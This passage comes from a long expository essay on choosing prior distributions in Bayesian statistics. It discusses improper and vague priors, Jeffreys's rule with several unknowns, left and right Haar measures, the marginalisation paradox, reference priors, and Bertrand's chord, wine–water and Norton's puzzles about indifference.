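where the two averages determine the positive numbers a and b. This prior is proper, and after an empty count of length t we only have to replace b with b + t. The expected rate falls from a/b to a/(b + t), so a short count changes it little and a long one changes it a lot. Nothing diverges, and one second of silence no longer proves that the source is inert.

This is a good answer for someone who has such records. But 1/λ still can't be used alone when the count is zero, so in this case it fails as a prior for someone who knows nothing about the scale, which was its original purpose.

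### Cut-offs and vague proper priors

A more common reply is that real quantities have limits. No laboratory source decays infinitely fast, and no real measurement has an infinite standard deviation. This reply works well when the posterior is already proper, because the exact limits then hardly matter, as with the posterior means for 3 decays.

If the posterior is improper, the choice of limits matters. A physicist who knows that a rate is at least one event per thousand minutes can use that as the lower limit and accept the result. But people rarely know a positive lower limit for a rate or a difference between groups that may be zero. Berger (2004), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, recommends trying several limits and checking how much the answer changes.

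Some analysts use a very spread-out proper prior instead of a sharp cut-off. For the variance τ², a popular choice has been

(τ²)^(−1−ε) e^(−ε/τ²)

with a small ε such as 0.001. This has a finite total, but it approaches the 1/τ prior as ε approaches zero. Berger argues that such priors can only hide the problem. Someone who uses the improper version may notice that the calculation fails to converge, while the vague version gives a normal-looking answer that mostly reflects ε. In the coaching example, Gelman found that this prior strongly constrained the results both with ε = 1 and with ε = 0.001. With a flat prior, the data supported a range of values up to about 20 points on the test.

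Kass and Wasserman make the same point about a normal prior on ln τ with a huge variance. If the data only suggest that τ is small, the interval for τ never stabilizes as we increase the prior variance. They conclude that an improper posterior is a warning about the likelihood, so a proper prior also needs care. This warning can go unnoticed, because a complicated model can have an improper posterior without producing obvious numerical errors.

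With plenty of data, they consider the problem a technicality. Suppose there are 50 groups instead of five, and their averages vary five times as much as measurement error alone would explain. The likelihood at τ = 0 is then about 10^(−25) of its peak value. The 1/τ posterior still has infinite total weight, but if it is cut off below τ = one trillionth, values of τ below 0.1 get less than one part in 10^20 of the probability. An analyst who ignored those values would get a sensible and stable answer.

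When there are few groups, Gelman uses a prior that includes some of our real knowledge, but not all of it. The test in the coaching example has scores from 200 to 800, so a standard deviation of more than 100 points between schools is unrealistic. A prior that falls off gently at large τ can express this while staying finite at zero. By 2018, when he wrote *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman had moved away from the flat prior and favoured the positive half of a normal distribution. Like Jaynes, he deals with the infinite total weight by adding information, though he doesn't start from 1/τ.

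### Limits of proper priors

A more formal defence applies when the posterior is proper. In the example of the 3 decays, if λ is limited to between 0.1 and 10 per minute, the bounded posterior is the full posterior cut off at those limits and rescaled to total 1. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full posterior is therefore minus the logarithm of the share of the full posterior within the limits. That share is 99.7 per cent, which gives a divergence of about 0.004 bits.

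As the limits widen to cover all positive values, the share approaches 1 and the divergence approaches zero. *The formal definition of reference priors* (Berger, Bernardo and Sun, 2009) proves that this happens whenever the full posterior has a finite total. We can then treat the improper prior as a shortcut for a proper one whose limits are wide but hard to specify. When the count is zero, there is no full posterior, so we can't use this shortcut.

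This argument is too broad because it would justify any improper prior that gives a proper posterior. Berger and colleagues repeat a counterexample by Fraser, Monette and Ng. In it, the positive whole numbers form a family tree in which each number n has two children, 2n and 2n + 1, and the number 1 counts as its own parent. Someone picks a number θ and reports x, which is θ's parent or one of its two children, each with probability 1/3. We have to infer θ from x.

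θ could be the parent of x or either of x's two children. A flat prior makes these three equally probable, so it gives a probability of 2/3 that θ is a child of x. But that is true only when the person reported θ's parent, which happens a third of the time whatever θ is.

To see why the limit fails, suppose that θ has a flat prior from 1 to some large N. About half of all reports x are then above N/2. For these reports, θ can't be a child of x, because the child would be larger than N, so the bounded posterior gives the parent probability 1. The unbounded posterior gives it only 1/3. A large enough N removes the disagreement for any particular x, but about half of all reports will still be above N/2.

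Mervyn Stone had found a similar inconsistency with random strings of symbols, where a flat prior gives a probability of 3/4 to an event that happens a quarter of the time. Kass and Wasserman explain that he proposed a stricter test, which requires the posteriors from the bounded and unbounded priors to become close for the data that the bounded prior makes likely, not just for each fixed set of data. Berger and colleagues use a version that averages the divergence between the two posteriors over the data. They call a prior permissible if it passes this test and gives a proper posterior for every possible result.

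The 1/θ prior gives the right probability in the family tree example. The parent of x is about x/2 and the two children are about 2x, so the parent has four times the weight of each child. The children together therefore get a probability of about 1/3, which matches the true frequency. The upper limit N also matters less, because the disagreement can only arise when θ is between N/4 and N. A flat prior gives that range 75 per cent of its weight for any N, while 1/θ gives it about ln 4/ln N, which is still 10 per cent when N is a million but approaches zero as N grows.

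Berger and colleagues also prove that a flat prior on a location parameter is permissible for a single measurement, unless the data's distribution has extraordinarily heavy tails. For waiting times, ln σ is a location parameter for the logarithm of the data, so the prior 1/σ, which is flat in ln σ, is permissible too. The prior 1/λ is not permissible for a count over a fixed time, because the count can always be zero.

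Statisticians disagree about what such results prove. According to *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011), Lindley concluded in 1973 that the rules of probability require every prior to be proper. Bernardo and Smith accepted improper priors as approximations but denied that they represent ignorance. Their position fits the mathematics better than Lindley's requirement or the claim that 1/x represents ignorance. Someone who uses 1/σ for waiting times only has to believe that σ lies within some very wide limits, and that the limits are far enough from the values the data favour that their exact position makes no difference.

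## Several unknowns at once

Repeated measurements of a length usually involve two unknowns, the true length μ and the standard deviation σ of the errors. Jeffreys had two ways of choosing a prior for the pair, and they give different priors. The difference is small for two unknowns but grows with the number of unknowns.

### An extra factor of 1/σ

With several unknowns, the Fisher information is a matrix with a row and a column for each unknown, and Jeffreys's general rule takes the square root of its determinant. For one normal measurement, the information is 1/σ² about μ and 2/σ² about σ, and the other two entries are zero. The determinant is therefore 2/σ⁴, and the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ². If we instead apply the rule to each unknown while holding the other fixed, we get a flat prior for μ and 1/σ for σ, which multiply to 1/σ.

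The extra factor comes from the mean. The general rule gives equal weight to equal numbers of standard errors, and more standard errors fit into a given range of μ when σ is small.

A normal density at its centre is proportional to 1/σ, so the extra factor of 1/σ acts like one more measurement exactly equal to the true mean. With five real measurements, it shortens the 95 per cent interval for the mean by 17 per cent. The 1/σ prior gives the same interval as Student's t-test, which contains the true mean in 95 per cent of repetitions, whereas the shorter interval contains it in only about 92 per cent.

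### Many means with one shared variance

Jeffreys rejected 1/σ² because of how the general rule treats several groups of measurements with different means but the same σ. Each mean adds a factor of 1/σ, so the rule gives σ^(−(k+1)) for k means.

Kass and Wasserman illustrate the objection with 30 measurements. Under either prior, the posterior for each mean is a t distribution, whose width depends on its degrees of freedom. These are roughly the number of independent deviations for estimating σ. The general rule gives 30 degrees of freedom whether we estimate one mean or ten. For the same group average and pooled variance, we would therefore be just as sure of one mean after estimating nine others from the same data. With the 1/σ prior, the degrees of freedom fall from 29 for one mean to 20 for ten.

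To remedy this, Jeffreys treated the means as a priori independent of σ and applied the rule to σ with the means held fixed. This gives the prior 1/σ for any number of means. He recommended treating location parameters separately in this way in general.

The unmodified rule can fail badly, as in an example that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Suppose we measure each of k objects twice with one instrument, whose errors have variance σ². The squared deviations from a pair's average have an expected sum of σ², so their total S over all pairs is about kσ². The posterior mean of σ² under the general rule is S/(2k − 2), or about half the true value. The prior's k extra factors of 1/σ halve the estimate because they have the same effect as k further measurements with no error, one for each pair.

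More data makes this worse. With 1000 pairs and a true variance of 1, the posterior centres on about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the true value is more than 30 standard deviations away. Under the 1/σ prior, the posterior mean is S/(k − 2), which approaches the true variance as k grows.

### Left and right invariance

The priors 1/σ and 1/σ² are invariant under different changes. Suppose we move the zero of the scale and change the unit, so that a reading x becomes a + bx. The mean becomes a + bμ and the standard deviation becomes bσ. A small rectangle with sides dμ and dσ then has sides b dμ and b dσ, so its area is multiplied by b². Dividing by σ² cancels this factor, but dividing by σ leaves one factor of b, so only 1/σ² gives each region the same weight in every unit. The argument from the two watches, extended to two unknowns, therefore leads to 1/σ², which Jeffreys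 rejected.

For the other kind of invariance, think of each pair (μ, σ) as an operation that turns a standard error u, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, into the reading μ + σu. If we start from a different standard, a + bu, the reading is

μ + σ(a + bu) = (μ + aσ) + bσu

so μ becomes μ + aσ and σ becomes bσ. With a = 1 and b = 2, this amounts to describing a normal distribution by its 84th percentile and the width of its central 68 per cent, instead of by its mean and standard deviation. The change slides the rectangle sideways, which doesn't alter its area, and stretches it only in the σ direction. The area grows by b, and dividing by σ cancels this.

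For example, take the region where μ is between 0 and 1 metre and σ is between 1 and 2 metres.

| Description of the region | Weight under 1/σ² | Weight under 1/σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and σ, in metres | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Mean and σ, in centimetres | 0.5 | 69.3 |
| 84th percentile and central width, in metres | 0.25 | 0.693 |

Mathematicians call 1/σ² the left Haar measure and 1/σ the right Haar measure. The left measure is unchanged when a new shift or stretch is applied after the old one, and the right measure is unchanged when it is applied before. The two differ because the order of shifts and stretches matters. Doubling 3 and then adding 1 gives 7, but adding 1 and then doubling gives 8. The order of two stretches doesn't matter, so a scale parameter on its own has just one invariant measure, 1/σ.

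In each row of the table, the weights of all regions change by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. Neither kind of invariance therefore rules out the other prior for estimation. Kass and Wasserman list several further arguments for the right-invariant prior, including that its posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies exactly in problems with this kind of symmetry, as they did for the mean of five measurements.

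Peter McCullagh pointed out a drawback of the right-invariant prior. If x has a Cauchy distribution with centre μ and scale σ, then 1/x also has a Cauchy distribution, with a different centre and scale. If we record 1/x, use the right-invariant prior and convert back to μ and σ, we get 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)) instead of 1/σ. The left-invariant prior gives 1/σ² whether we record x or 1/x. Choosing 1/σ gives better intervals but makes the prior depend on how we record the data.

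### Jaynes's transformation of location and scale

Jaynes also wanted 1/σ, and in *Prior Probabilities* he derived it from two equally ignorant observers. But he related their problems by an unusual transformation:

μ′ = μ + b, σ′ = aσ, x′ − μ′ = a(x − μ)

The transformation multiplies σ and the errors by a factor a, but does not multiply the mean. The area of a small rectangle in the plane of the mean and σ is therefore multiplied by a, and the invariant prior is proportional to 1/σ.

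A real change of unit multiplies the mean as well as the standard error. A length of 5 centimetres with a standard error of 0.1 becomes 50 millimetres with a standard error of 1. Under Jaynes's transformation with a = 10 and b = 0, the standard error becomes 1 but the length is still 5. Nobody could use this transformation to convert a reading x into x′ without already knowing μ.

Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, object that this transformation is no longer a simultaneous shift and stretch, so the original reason for demanding invariance is lost. I think they are right. The transformation expresses the sensible judgment that the size of the errors gives no information about the length. But Jeffreys had simply stated that judgment as an assumption, and Jaynes builds it into his derivation.

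Podobnik and Živko also show that 1/σ² conflicts with the prior for a known mean. If we use 1/σ² as the joint prior for μ and σ and then learn μ exactly, our prior for σ is 1/σ², but someone who knew μ from the start would use 1/σ. The joint prior 1/σ avoids this conflict. Podobnik and Živko instead deny that ignorance has a probability distribution, and multiply the likelihood by what they call a consistency factor, which has no meaning before the data arrive.

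### Two routes to the same posterior

In 1972 Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid found a different kind of conflict, now called the marginalisation paradox. With James Zidek, they published many more examples in 1973. *Improper posteriors are not improper* (2017) describes the simplest one, which we can restate using two radioactive sources. The first decays at a rate θφ and the second at a rate φ, so θ is the ratio of the rates. We wait a time x for a decay from the first source and a time y for a decay from the second, and want to know θ.

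Suppose that θ is either 1 or 4, with equal prior probability, and that the second wait was twice as long as the first.

One route uses only the ratio of the waits, z = y/x. Its density doesn't involve φ:

θ/(θ + z)²

With z = 2, this is 1/9 for θ = 1 and 4/36 = 1/9 for θ = 4, so the probability that θ = 1 stays at 1/2.

The other route uses both waits and gives φ a prior. The likelihood is θφ² e^(−φ(θx + y)). With a flat prior on φ, integrating over φ gives an expression proportional to

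θ/(θ + z)³

This is 1/27 for θ = 1 and 1/54 for θ = 4, so the probability that θ = 1 is now 2/3.

The second answer also depends on the data only through z, but no prior on θ makes the short route, which uses z alone, give this answer for every z. Such a prior would have to contain the factor 1/(θ + z), which involves the data. Dawid, Stone and Zidek proved that two such routes always agree if the prior is proper, and blamed the conflict on the improper prior.

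The conflict disappears if φ has a 1/φ prior, because the long route then gives θ/(θ + z)², the same as the short one. According to *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017), Stone and Dawid attributed the agreement to 1/φ being the usual prior for a scale parameter.

The prior 1/σ works less well for the normal distribution when we want to estimate the ratio ζ = μ/σ, which engineers call a signal-to-noise ratio. The sum of the readings divided by the square root of the sum of their squares has a distribution that depends only on ζ, so we can again take the short route and infer ζ from this statistic alone. Since μ = ζσ, a small area dμ dσ equals σ dζ dσ. The joint prior 1/σ therefore becomes flat in σ for each value of ζ, and the two routes disagree. The prior 1/σ², which Jeffreys rejected for estimating means, becomes 1/σ, and the two routes agree, which removes the paradox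 for this ratio.

### Jaynes's reply and the meaning of a limit

In *Paradoxes of Probability Theory*, a 1994 draft chapter of his textbook, Jaynes denied that there was a paradox. He argued that the two people should expect different answers because the person on the long route uses prior information about φ and the person on the short route has none. For example, if we knew φ, a first wait much shorter than 1/φ would favour θ = 4, whatever the ratio of the waits.

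He added that a proper prior for φ doesn't make the two people agree. It makes the long-route answer depend on the actual waits, so we no longer have reason to expect it to match an answer based on their ratio. The 1973 proof assumes that the long-route answer depends only on z, which isn't true in this example if the prior for φ is proper. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply to such cases. Jaynes credited Donald Fraser with making this point in the original discussion.

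Jaynes considered the agreement under 1/φ the important discovery. Adding an unknown with this prior doesn't change what we conclude about θ, so he proposed defining complete ignorance by such agreement. For the ratio μ/σ, the prior 1/σ² gives this agreement, although Jaynes thought no prior would and inferred that the mere existence of σ is information. His definition can still be used, but the prior for complete ignorance about σ then depends on which other quantity we ask about.

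We now give φ a proper prior with density b e^(−bφ), where b is a fixed time. This density is almost flat for rates well below 1/b, and becomes flatter as b shrinks. If the second wait is again twice the first, the probability that θ = 1 is as follows.

| First wait | Probability that θ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.01b | 21% |
| 0.1b | 32% |
| b | 57% |
| 10b | 66% |
| 100b | 67% |

Averaged over the first waits that this prior predicts, the probability is exactly 50 per cent, the short-route answer. For any fixed pair of waits, the probability approaches 2/3 as b shrinks, because the waits become long compared with b. But the prior also predicts shorter waits when b is smaller. Whatever b is, the first wait exceeds 10b in only about 5 per cent of the cases where the second is twice as long. So 2/3 is a poor approximation for nearly all the data we would expect.

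In *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law* (2007), Wallstrom argues that this difference explains the whole dispute. In a 1996 critique of Jaynes's chapter, Dawid, Stone and Zidek agreed with him that an infinite quantity makes sense only as a limit of finite ones. Jaynes and Jeffreys took the limit for each fixed set of data, whereas Stone wanted the approximation to be good on average over the data that the proper prior predicts. The flat prior failed this stricter test in the family tree example, and the flat prior on φ fails it too. The 1/φ prior passes, as the 1/x prior did for waiting times.

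Wallstrom shows that if a posterior for all the unknowns passes Stone's test, so does the posterior it implies for any one of them. On this view, the posterior for μ/σ under the 1/σ prior is sound, and it is a mistake to expect Bayes' rule to reproduce it from a reduced set of data. Stone also proved that in problems with a symmetry of this kind, only the right-invariant prior can pass his test, which is a good reason to prefer 1/σ to 1/σ² for normal data.

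This solution doesn't extend very far. With several correlated quantities, the relevant group includes every way of mixing them, and no ignorance prior for that group appears to pass the test. Wallstrom concludes that the paradox is still a serious challenge to the programme of Jeffreys and Jaynes.

Later papers question the short route. If φ has an improper prior, every range of θ and z has infinite total weight, as *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* points out, so the probability of θ given z alone is infinity divided by infinity. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) uses the examples to warn against calculating with improper priors as if they obeyed all the rules for proper priors. Hirotugu Akaike suggested in 1980 that an improper prior is better understood as a limit of proper priors adapted to the data. That fits the table well, since we have to see the first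 wait and then choose a b much smaller than it to get 2/3.

### Ranking the unknowns

Treating the unknowns separately, as Jeffreys did, can also mislead, because flat priors that are harmless for each unknown can together be very informative about a combination of them. Kass and Wasserman describe an example that Bradley Efron emphasised, in which we measure many unknown means once each with a standard error of 1 and give each a flat prior. Suppose there are 100 means, all of them actually zero. The squares of the readings add up to about 100, and the posterior mean for the sum of the squared means is 100 more than that, or about 200. The posterior standard deviation is only about 24, although the true sum is zero.

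José Bernardo and James Berger therefore let the prior depend on which quantity is of interest. Kass and Wasserman explain the method for one quantity of interest and one other unknown. Bernardo and Berger first hold the quantity of interest fixed and find the reference prior for the other unknown. They then average the likelihood over that prior, so that only the quantity of interest remains unknown, and find its reference prior. The joint prior is the product of the two. When there are more unknowns, they rank these by importance and work through them in order. In the paired-measurements example, ranking σ first gives 1/σ and removes the error in the variance.

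Berger was still defending this approach in 2025, when he called the general rule great for one unknown and bad in higher dimensions. One of his examples has 1000 categories and three observations, two in category 240 and one in category 876. The general rule in effect adds half an observation to each category, or 500 in all. Category 240 therefore gets a posterior mean of only 2.5/503, or about 0.005, while the 998 empty categories together get more than 99 per cent of the probability.

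If we rank category 240 first, its chance gets the same prior that Jeffreys's rule gives a coin's chance of heads, and the posterior mean is 2.5/4, or 0.625. That is much more sensible. But if we repeat the calculation with each of the other categories ranked first in turn, category 876 gets 0.375 and each empty category gets 0.125. The thousand posterior means add up to about 126 instead of 1, so they can't all belong to one state of belief.

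The ordered method also gives up part of the invariance that made the general rule attractive. We can still replace σ by σ² without changing any conclusions, but a new quantity that mixes the unknowns can change the joint prior. For normal data, ranking either μ or σ first gives 1/σ. Ranking μ/σ first gives

1/(σ√(σ² + μ²/2))

Two people with the same data and no other information will then disagree about the probability that μ is positive, just because one of them was more interested in the ratio. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prior describes what someone knows, as is the general rule's dependence on the design of an experiment.

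### Models with many barely measurable unknowns

Ranking also assumes that we know which unknowns matter. Many scientific models have dozens of unknowns, but the data can determine only a few combinations of them. In *Far from Asymptopia*, Abbott and Machta tested the general rule on such models.

Their main example is a radioactive source that contains several isotopes in equal proportions. The total signal is an average of exponential decays, e^(−kt), and the unknowns are the decay rates k. They varied the number of isotopes from 1 to 26. Every model describes 26 readings taken between times 1 and 5, with noise of 0.1 on a signal that starts at 1. Beyond about three, extra isotopes hardly change the signals the model can produce.

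With three rates, the general rule gave a reasonable fit. With 26, the posterior's average prediction was more than 20 noise standard deviations from the best fit across all readings combined, and the information expected from the data fell below 1 bit. With the optimal prior for finite data, the expected information stayed about the same for any number of rates above three.

The general rule also violated the balance condition for that optimal prior. With 26 rates, the largest expected information gain was more than 500 bits above the average. For two models of enzyme reactions, the excess was about 14 bits with three unknown rates and about 28 bits with eight.

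The cause is the same as with the paired measurements. The general rule weights a region by its volume in standard errors, and this volume includes directions much shorter than one standard error. Abbott and Machta illustrate this with a long, thin cone. The experiment can measure position along the cone's length but is too small to detect its width. If the cone has 25 width directions, all shrinking in proportion to the distance from the tip, the prior along the length is proportional to the 25th power of that distance. A point halfway along gets about one 33-millionth of the density at the thick end. If a reading with a standard error of 1 puts the position at 10, the undetectable widths shift the posterior peak to about 12.

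Repeating the experiment enough times would make every direction measurable, but the general rule gives the same prior however many repetitions we plan. Abbott and Machta note that some directions in real models are commonly 10^10 times less important than the main one, so making them measurable would take 10^20 repetitions. Their main examples are simplified, but they argue that many models in biology and other sciences have the same geometry.

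Their optimal prior is difficult to compute. *Variational inference for approximate objective priors using neural networks* (2025) addresses the related problem of approximating reference priors numerically. Abbott and Machta also tried a common prior for positive quantities, an independent log-normal distribution for each rate. This prior performed worse as they added rates, but with many rates it still did better than the general rule.

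## Whether invariance can serve as a general account of probability

The failures in models with many unknowns count against particular rules for choosing priors, and a better rule might avoid them. Objective Bayesians have hoped for a rule that gives a single correct prior for every state of information. Subjective Bayesians think there is no such rule and accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Both treat probability as a degree of belief, unlike the frequency and propensity interpretations. *Philosophies of Probability* (Williamson, 2005) reviews all four views.

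Jaynes limited the objective programme to what he called testable information, meaning that we can check whether any proposed prior agrees with it. An example is the statement that θ exceeds 10 with a probability of at least 90 per cent. A report that a colleague was pleased to hear that θ might exceed 100 is not testable in this sense. If we have no testable information, the prior has to come from a transformation group that someone must choose.

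### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 Bertrand asked how probable it is that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The chord is longer when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. The probability depends on which quantity we assume to be uniformly distributed.

| What we spread evenly | Probability of a long chord |
|---|---|
| The chord's distance from the centre | 1/2 |
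| The chord's direction from a point on the circle | 1/3 |
| The chord's midpoint over the area of the circle | 1/4 |

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that only 1/2 is right. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. Bertrand's question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so if it has a definite answer, that answer can't depend on them.

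Let r be the distance from the centre to the chord's midpoint. Because orientation doesn't matter, the density of midpoints depends only on r. To apply the same reasoning to size, consider a smaller circle with the same centre. Any straw that crosses it also crosses the larger one, and the two chords have the same midpoint. Jaynes showed that the two circles present the same problem only if the density per unit area is proportional to r^(q−2) for some positive q. The probability of a long chord is then (1/2)^q, which is 1/2 for q = 1 and 1/4 for q = 2. Evenly spread directions fail this test, because straws that meet one circle this way don't meet a smaller one the same way.

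Invariance under a change of position then determines q. Suppose a straw crosses two overlapping circles of the same size, with centres a distance b apart. If the midpoint of its chord in one circle is at a distance r from the centre, in a direction θ measured from the line joining the centres, the midpoint of its chord in the other circle is at a distance |r − b cos θ| from that circle's centre. For the same straws to have the same probability in both circles, r^(q−1) must equal |r − b cos θ|^(q−1) for every r and θ, which is true only if q = 1.

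Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested the result by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from the 128 successful tosses matched the predicted distribution very closely. Jaynes explained that any other distribution would differ from one circle to the next, and that someone who can barely hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences.

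Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes’ Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same three symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's answers, because the effect of moving the circle depends on how we pick the chord. Suppose we drop a small stone into the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is at the stone. If the circle moves, the stone stays where it is, so the invariant distribution is uniform over the floor and the answer is 1/4. Now suppose we instead spin a pointer fixed to the rim and draw the chord along it. Moving or enlarging the circle carries the pointer along without changing any angle, and if no direction is special, the answer is 1/3.

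According to Drory, the straws determined the answer, though Jaynes had introduced them as a harmless way to make Bertrand's question concrete. If so, the experiment confirms only that Jaynes described straw-tossing correctly, not that Bertrand's question has a single answer.

Choosing a group can still lead to accurate physical predictions. Bas van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, discusses a famous success, Buffon's needle, which is dropped on a floor marked with parallel lines two needle lengths apart. A flat prior on the needle's angle gives a probability of 1/π, or 0.318, that it crosses a line. A flat prior on the distance between the needle's ends, measured perpendicular to the lines, gives 0.25. Only the flat prior on the angle stays flat if we rotate the lines, and real tosses agree with 0.318. But van Fraassen stresses that such predictions succeed only when nature happens to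 have the symmetry we assumed.

He also describes Daniel Bernoulli's argument from the 1730s that chance could not explain why the six known planets all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the Sun's equator. Bernoulli treated all inclinations from 0 to 90 degrees as equally likely, which gave (1/12)⁶, or about 3 in 10 million. If we instead require the probabilities to stay the same when we rotate the orbits in space, the probability for one planet is 1 − cos 7.5°, or 0.0086. For six independent planets it is about 4 in 10 trillion, roughly a million times smaller than Bernoulli's. Bernoulli's conclusion still holds, but requiring this invariance assumes a hypothesis about how unrelated orbits would form, which we can't derive from ignorance alone.

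### Wine and water

Richard von Mises posed a similar puzzle about a mixture of wine and water. In van Fraassen's version, a glass holds 10 cubic centimetres of liquid, with at least 1 of wine and at least 1 of water. How probable is it that at least half is water?

Van Fraassen credits Peter Milne, who published a note on scale invariance in 1983, with showing that the 1/x prior fails here. The same prior resolved the conflict between the side and the volume of a cube.

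| Quantity with the 1/x prior | Range | Probability that at least half is water |
|---|---|---|
| Water as a share of the total | 0.1 to 0.9 | 26.8% |
| Wine as a share of the total | 0.1 to 0.9 | 73.2% |
| Ratio of wine to water | 1/9 to 9 | 50% |

The prior worked for the cube because the volume is a power of the side. The share of water is 1/(1 + x), where x is the ratio of wine to water. This isn't a power of x, so a density that is flat in the logarithm of x isn't flat in the logarithm of the share.

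Milne's example refutes the rule that every positive quantity should have a 1/x prior, but Jaynes had already rejected that rule. Jaynes's own condition isn't met here, because the shares and the ratio are pure numbers and don't change with the unit. One could create a suitable group of transformations by measuring wine in fluid ounces and water in cubic centimetres. Changing only one unit then multiplies the ratio by a constant, so the ratio gets the 1/x prior and the answer is 50 per cent. But someone who imagines a waiter pouring wine to a random height and topping up the glass with water would choose a flat prior on the share of wine. Nothing in von Mises's puzzle favours the 1/x prior on the ratio over this flat prior.

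In 1973 Jaynes suggested that the puzzle might leave so much unspecified that no prior could satisfy every resulting invariance. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, notes that this admission is missing from Jaynes's later textbook, where Jaynes calls complete ignorance too vague to define a problem. Norton considers that reply circular because it excludes the cases Jaynes's method can't handle.

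Norton also gives a version in which the symmetry is beyond dispute. If the ratio x of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2, so is the ratio of wine to water. Exchanging the words "wine" and "water" leaves the description unchanged, so the density must satisfy

p(1/x)/x = x p(x)

A flat density on x, the ratio of water to wine, is not invariant under exchanging the two liquids. It gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water than wine, while a flat density on 1/x gives 1/3. The 1/x density is invariant, but so are infinitely many others, because we can choose any shape for x above 1 and use the invariance equation to determine the density below 1. This invariance fixes the probability of more water than wine at 1/2, but it doesn't determine how much more there is likely to be.

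### A hollow cube and two weighings

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld devised an example in which the prior depends on the order of two experiments. A hollow cube has an unknown volume v. We can fill it with liquid and weigh the liquid, or cut a rod to the length of its edge and weigh the rod. We choose units in which the liquid weighs v and the rod weighs v^(1/3), and assume that each weighing has a normal error with standard deviation 1.

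The liquid provides a Fisher information of 1 about the volume v, so Jeffreys's general rule gives a flat prior in v. The rod provides a Fisher information of 1 about the edge length, so the rule gives a flat prior in edge length. A change of variables turns this second prior into a density of v^(−2/3)/3 for the volume, which is four times as high at v = 1 as at v = 8. Shift invariance gives the same two priors, because moving the zero of the balance shifts the volume in one experiment and the edge length in the other.

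Suppose we do both experiments, and the liquid weighs 4.5 and the rod 1.5. These readings lie halfway between those expected for v = 1 and v = 8, so both values have the same likelihood. If we weighed the liquid first and then updated on the rod, the odds between equally narrow ranges around 1 and 8 are even. If we weighed the rod first, the odds are four to one in favour of the smaller cube. For any other readings, the two orders still give odds that differ by a factor of four.

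We can avoid this by treating the two weighings as one experiment, as Lewis did for two ways of observing decays. The information about v from the rod is the square of v^(−2/3)/3, and adding the 1 from the liquid gives

I(v) = 1 + v^(−4/3)/9

so the prior is proportional to √(1 + v^(−4/3)/9). It equals 1.054 at v = 1 and 1.003 at v = 8. The odds are now about 1.05 to 1 in favour of the smaller cube, whichever weighing comes first.

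However, we can write down this prior only if we know about both experiments in advance, including their precision. If the rod were weighed ten times as precisely, the prior odds would be about 2.7 to 1. Someone who has already weighed the liquid and then thinks of weighing the rod has to replace the original prior, although they have learned nothing new about the cube.

If we don't know the unit of length, invariance under a change of unit gives a single prior, since a 1/x prior for a cube's edge is equivalent to a 1/v prior for its volume. But this prior is unusable when the weighings have a fixed error, because they can't exclude volumes near zero and the posterior would have an infinite total. The transformation groups that suit the instruments give conflicting priors.

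### Life near Sirius and laws of nature

For a yes-or-no question there may be no quantity to rescale. The only transformations are then swaps of one answer for another, and the resulting probabilities depend on how we list the answers. In Shafer's example about life near Sirius, indifference gives life a probability of 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether we split "no life" into two cases.

Allowing only exchanges that respect what we know can leave probabilities undetermined. Suppose we know that life requires a planet. "Life" and "planets but no life" both imply planets, so we can exchange them. Each then has the same probability, a, and "no planets" has probability 1 − 2a, but a can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Giving "planets" and "no planets" equal probabilities would make a equal to 1/4, but those two cases aren't interchangeable, since only "planets" is divided into further cases.

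How we divide the cases can reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) considers one option worth 8 in one state of the world and 2 in another, and a rival option worth 1 and 7. If the two states are equally probable, the options' average values are 5 and 4, so the first option is better. If we split the second state into two with no relevant difference between them, and give each of the three states a probability of 1/3, the averages become 4 and 5, and the rival is better.

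Laws of nature raise the same difficulty. Consider the law that every sample of a certain compound dissolves in water. As with the chemist's jar, we can give "always dissolves" and "never dissolves" a prior weight of w each and spread the rest evenly. After n samples have all dissolved, the probability of the law is

w / (w + (1 − 2w)/(n + 1))

| Prior weight w on the law | After 10 samples | After 100 samples |
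|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four priors stay the same if we swap "dissolves" and "does not dissolve", so this symmetry gives no reason to prefer one of them. Wrinch and Jeffreys made w positive because of how we want science to work, but that reason doesn't determine the size of w. Changes of unit don't help with quantitative laws either. The exponent in the law of gravity is a pure number, the same in every unit of length, so changing the unit can't help us judge whether gravity weakens with exactly the second power of distance.

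### Norton's argument that ignorance is not a probability

Norton thinks these conflicts reveal something about ignorance itself. He accepts that beliefs should stay the same when we redescribe a problem in a perfectly symmetrical way, by which he means that relabelling the terms of one description produces the other, and repeating the relabelling restores the original. Exchanging wine and water meets this standard.

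Norton argues that Jaynes's two observers are not in exactly the same state of knowledge, because they know how their units are related. If X measures a time in minutes and X′ measures it in seconds, both know that the number X gets will be a sixtieth of the number X′ gets. Norton still concedes that Jaynes's conclusion is plausible.

This objection seems avoidable. Norton treats a shift along a line as two reflections, each of which is its own inverse. A change of unit can be broken up in the same way. Replacing x by y = 1/x, and then y by q/y, gives qx, and each step is its own inverse. If we are willing to treat a rate and its reciprocal waiting time alike, the 1/x prior satisfies even Norton's standard.

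His more serious objection is that perfect symmetries can contradict each other. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. If we replace x by 1 − x, we still know only that the new quantity lies between 0 and 1, and repeating the change restores x. Both statements are also true of the change from x to

1 − √(2x − x²)

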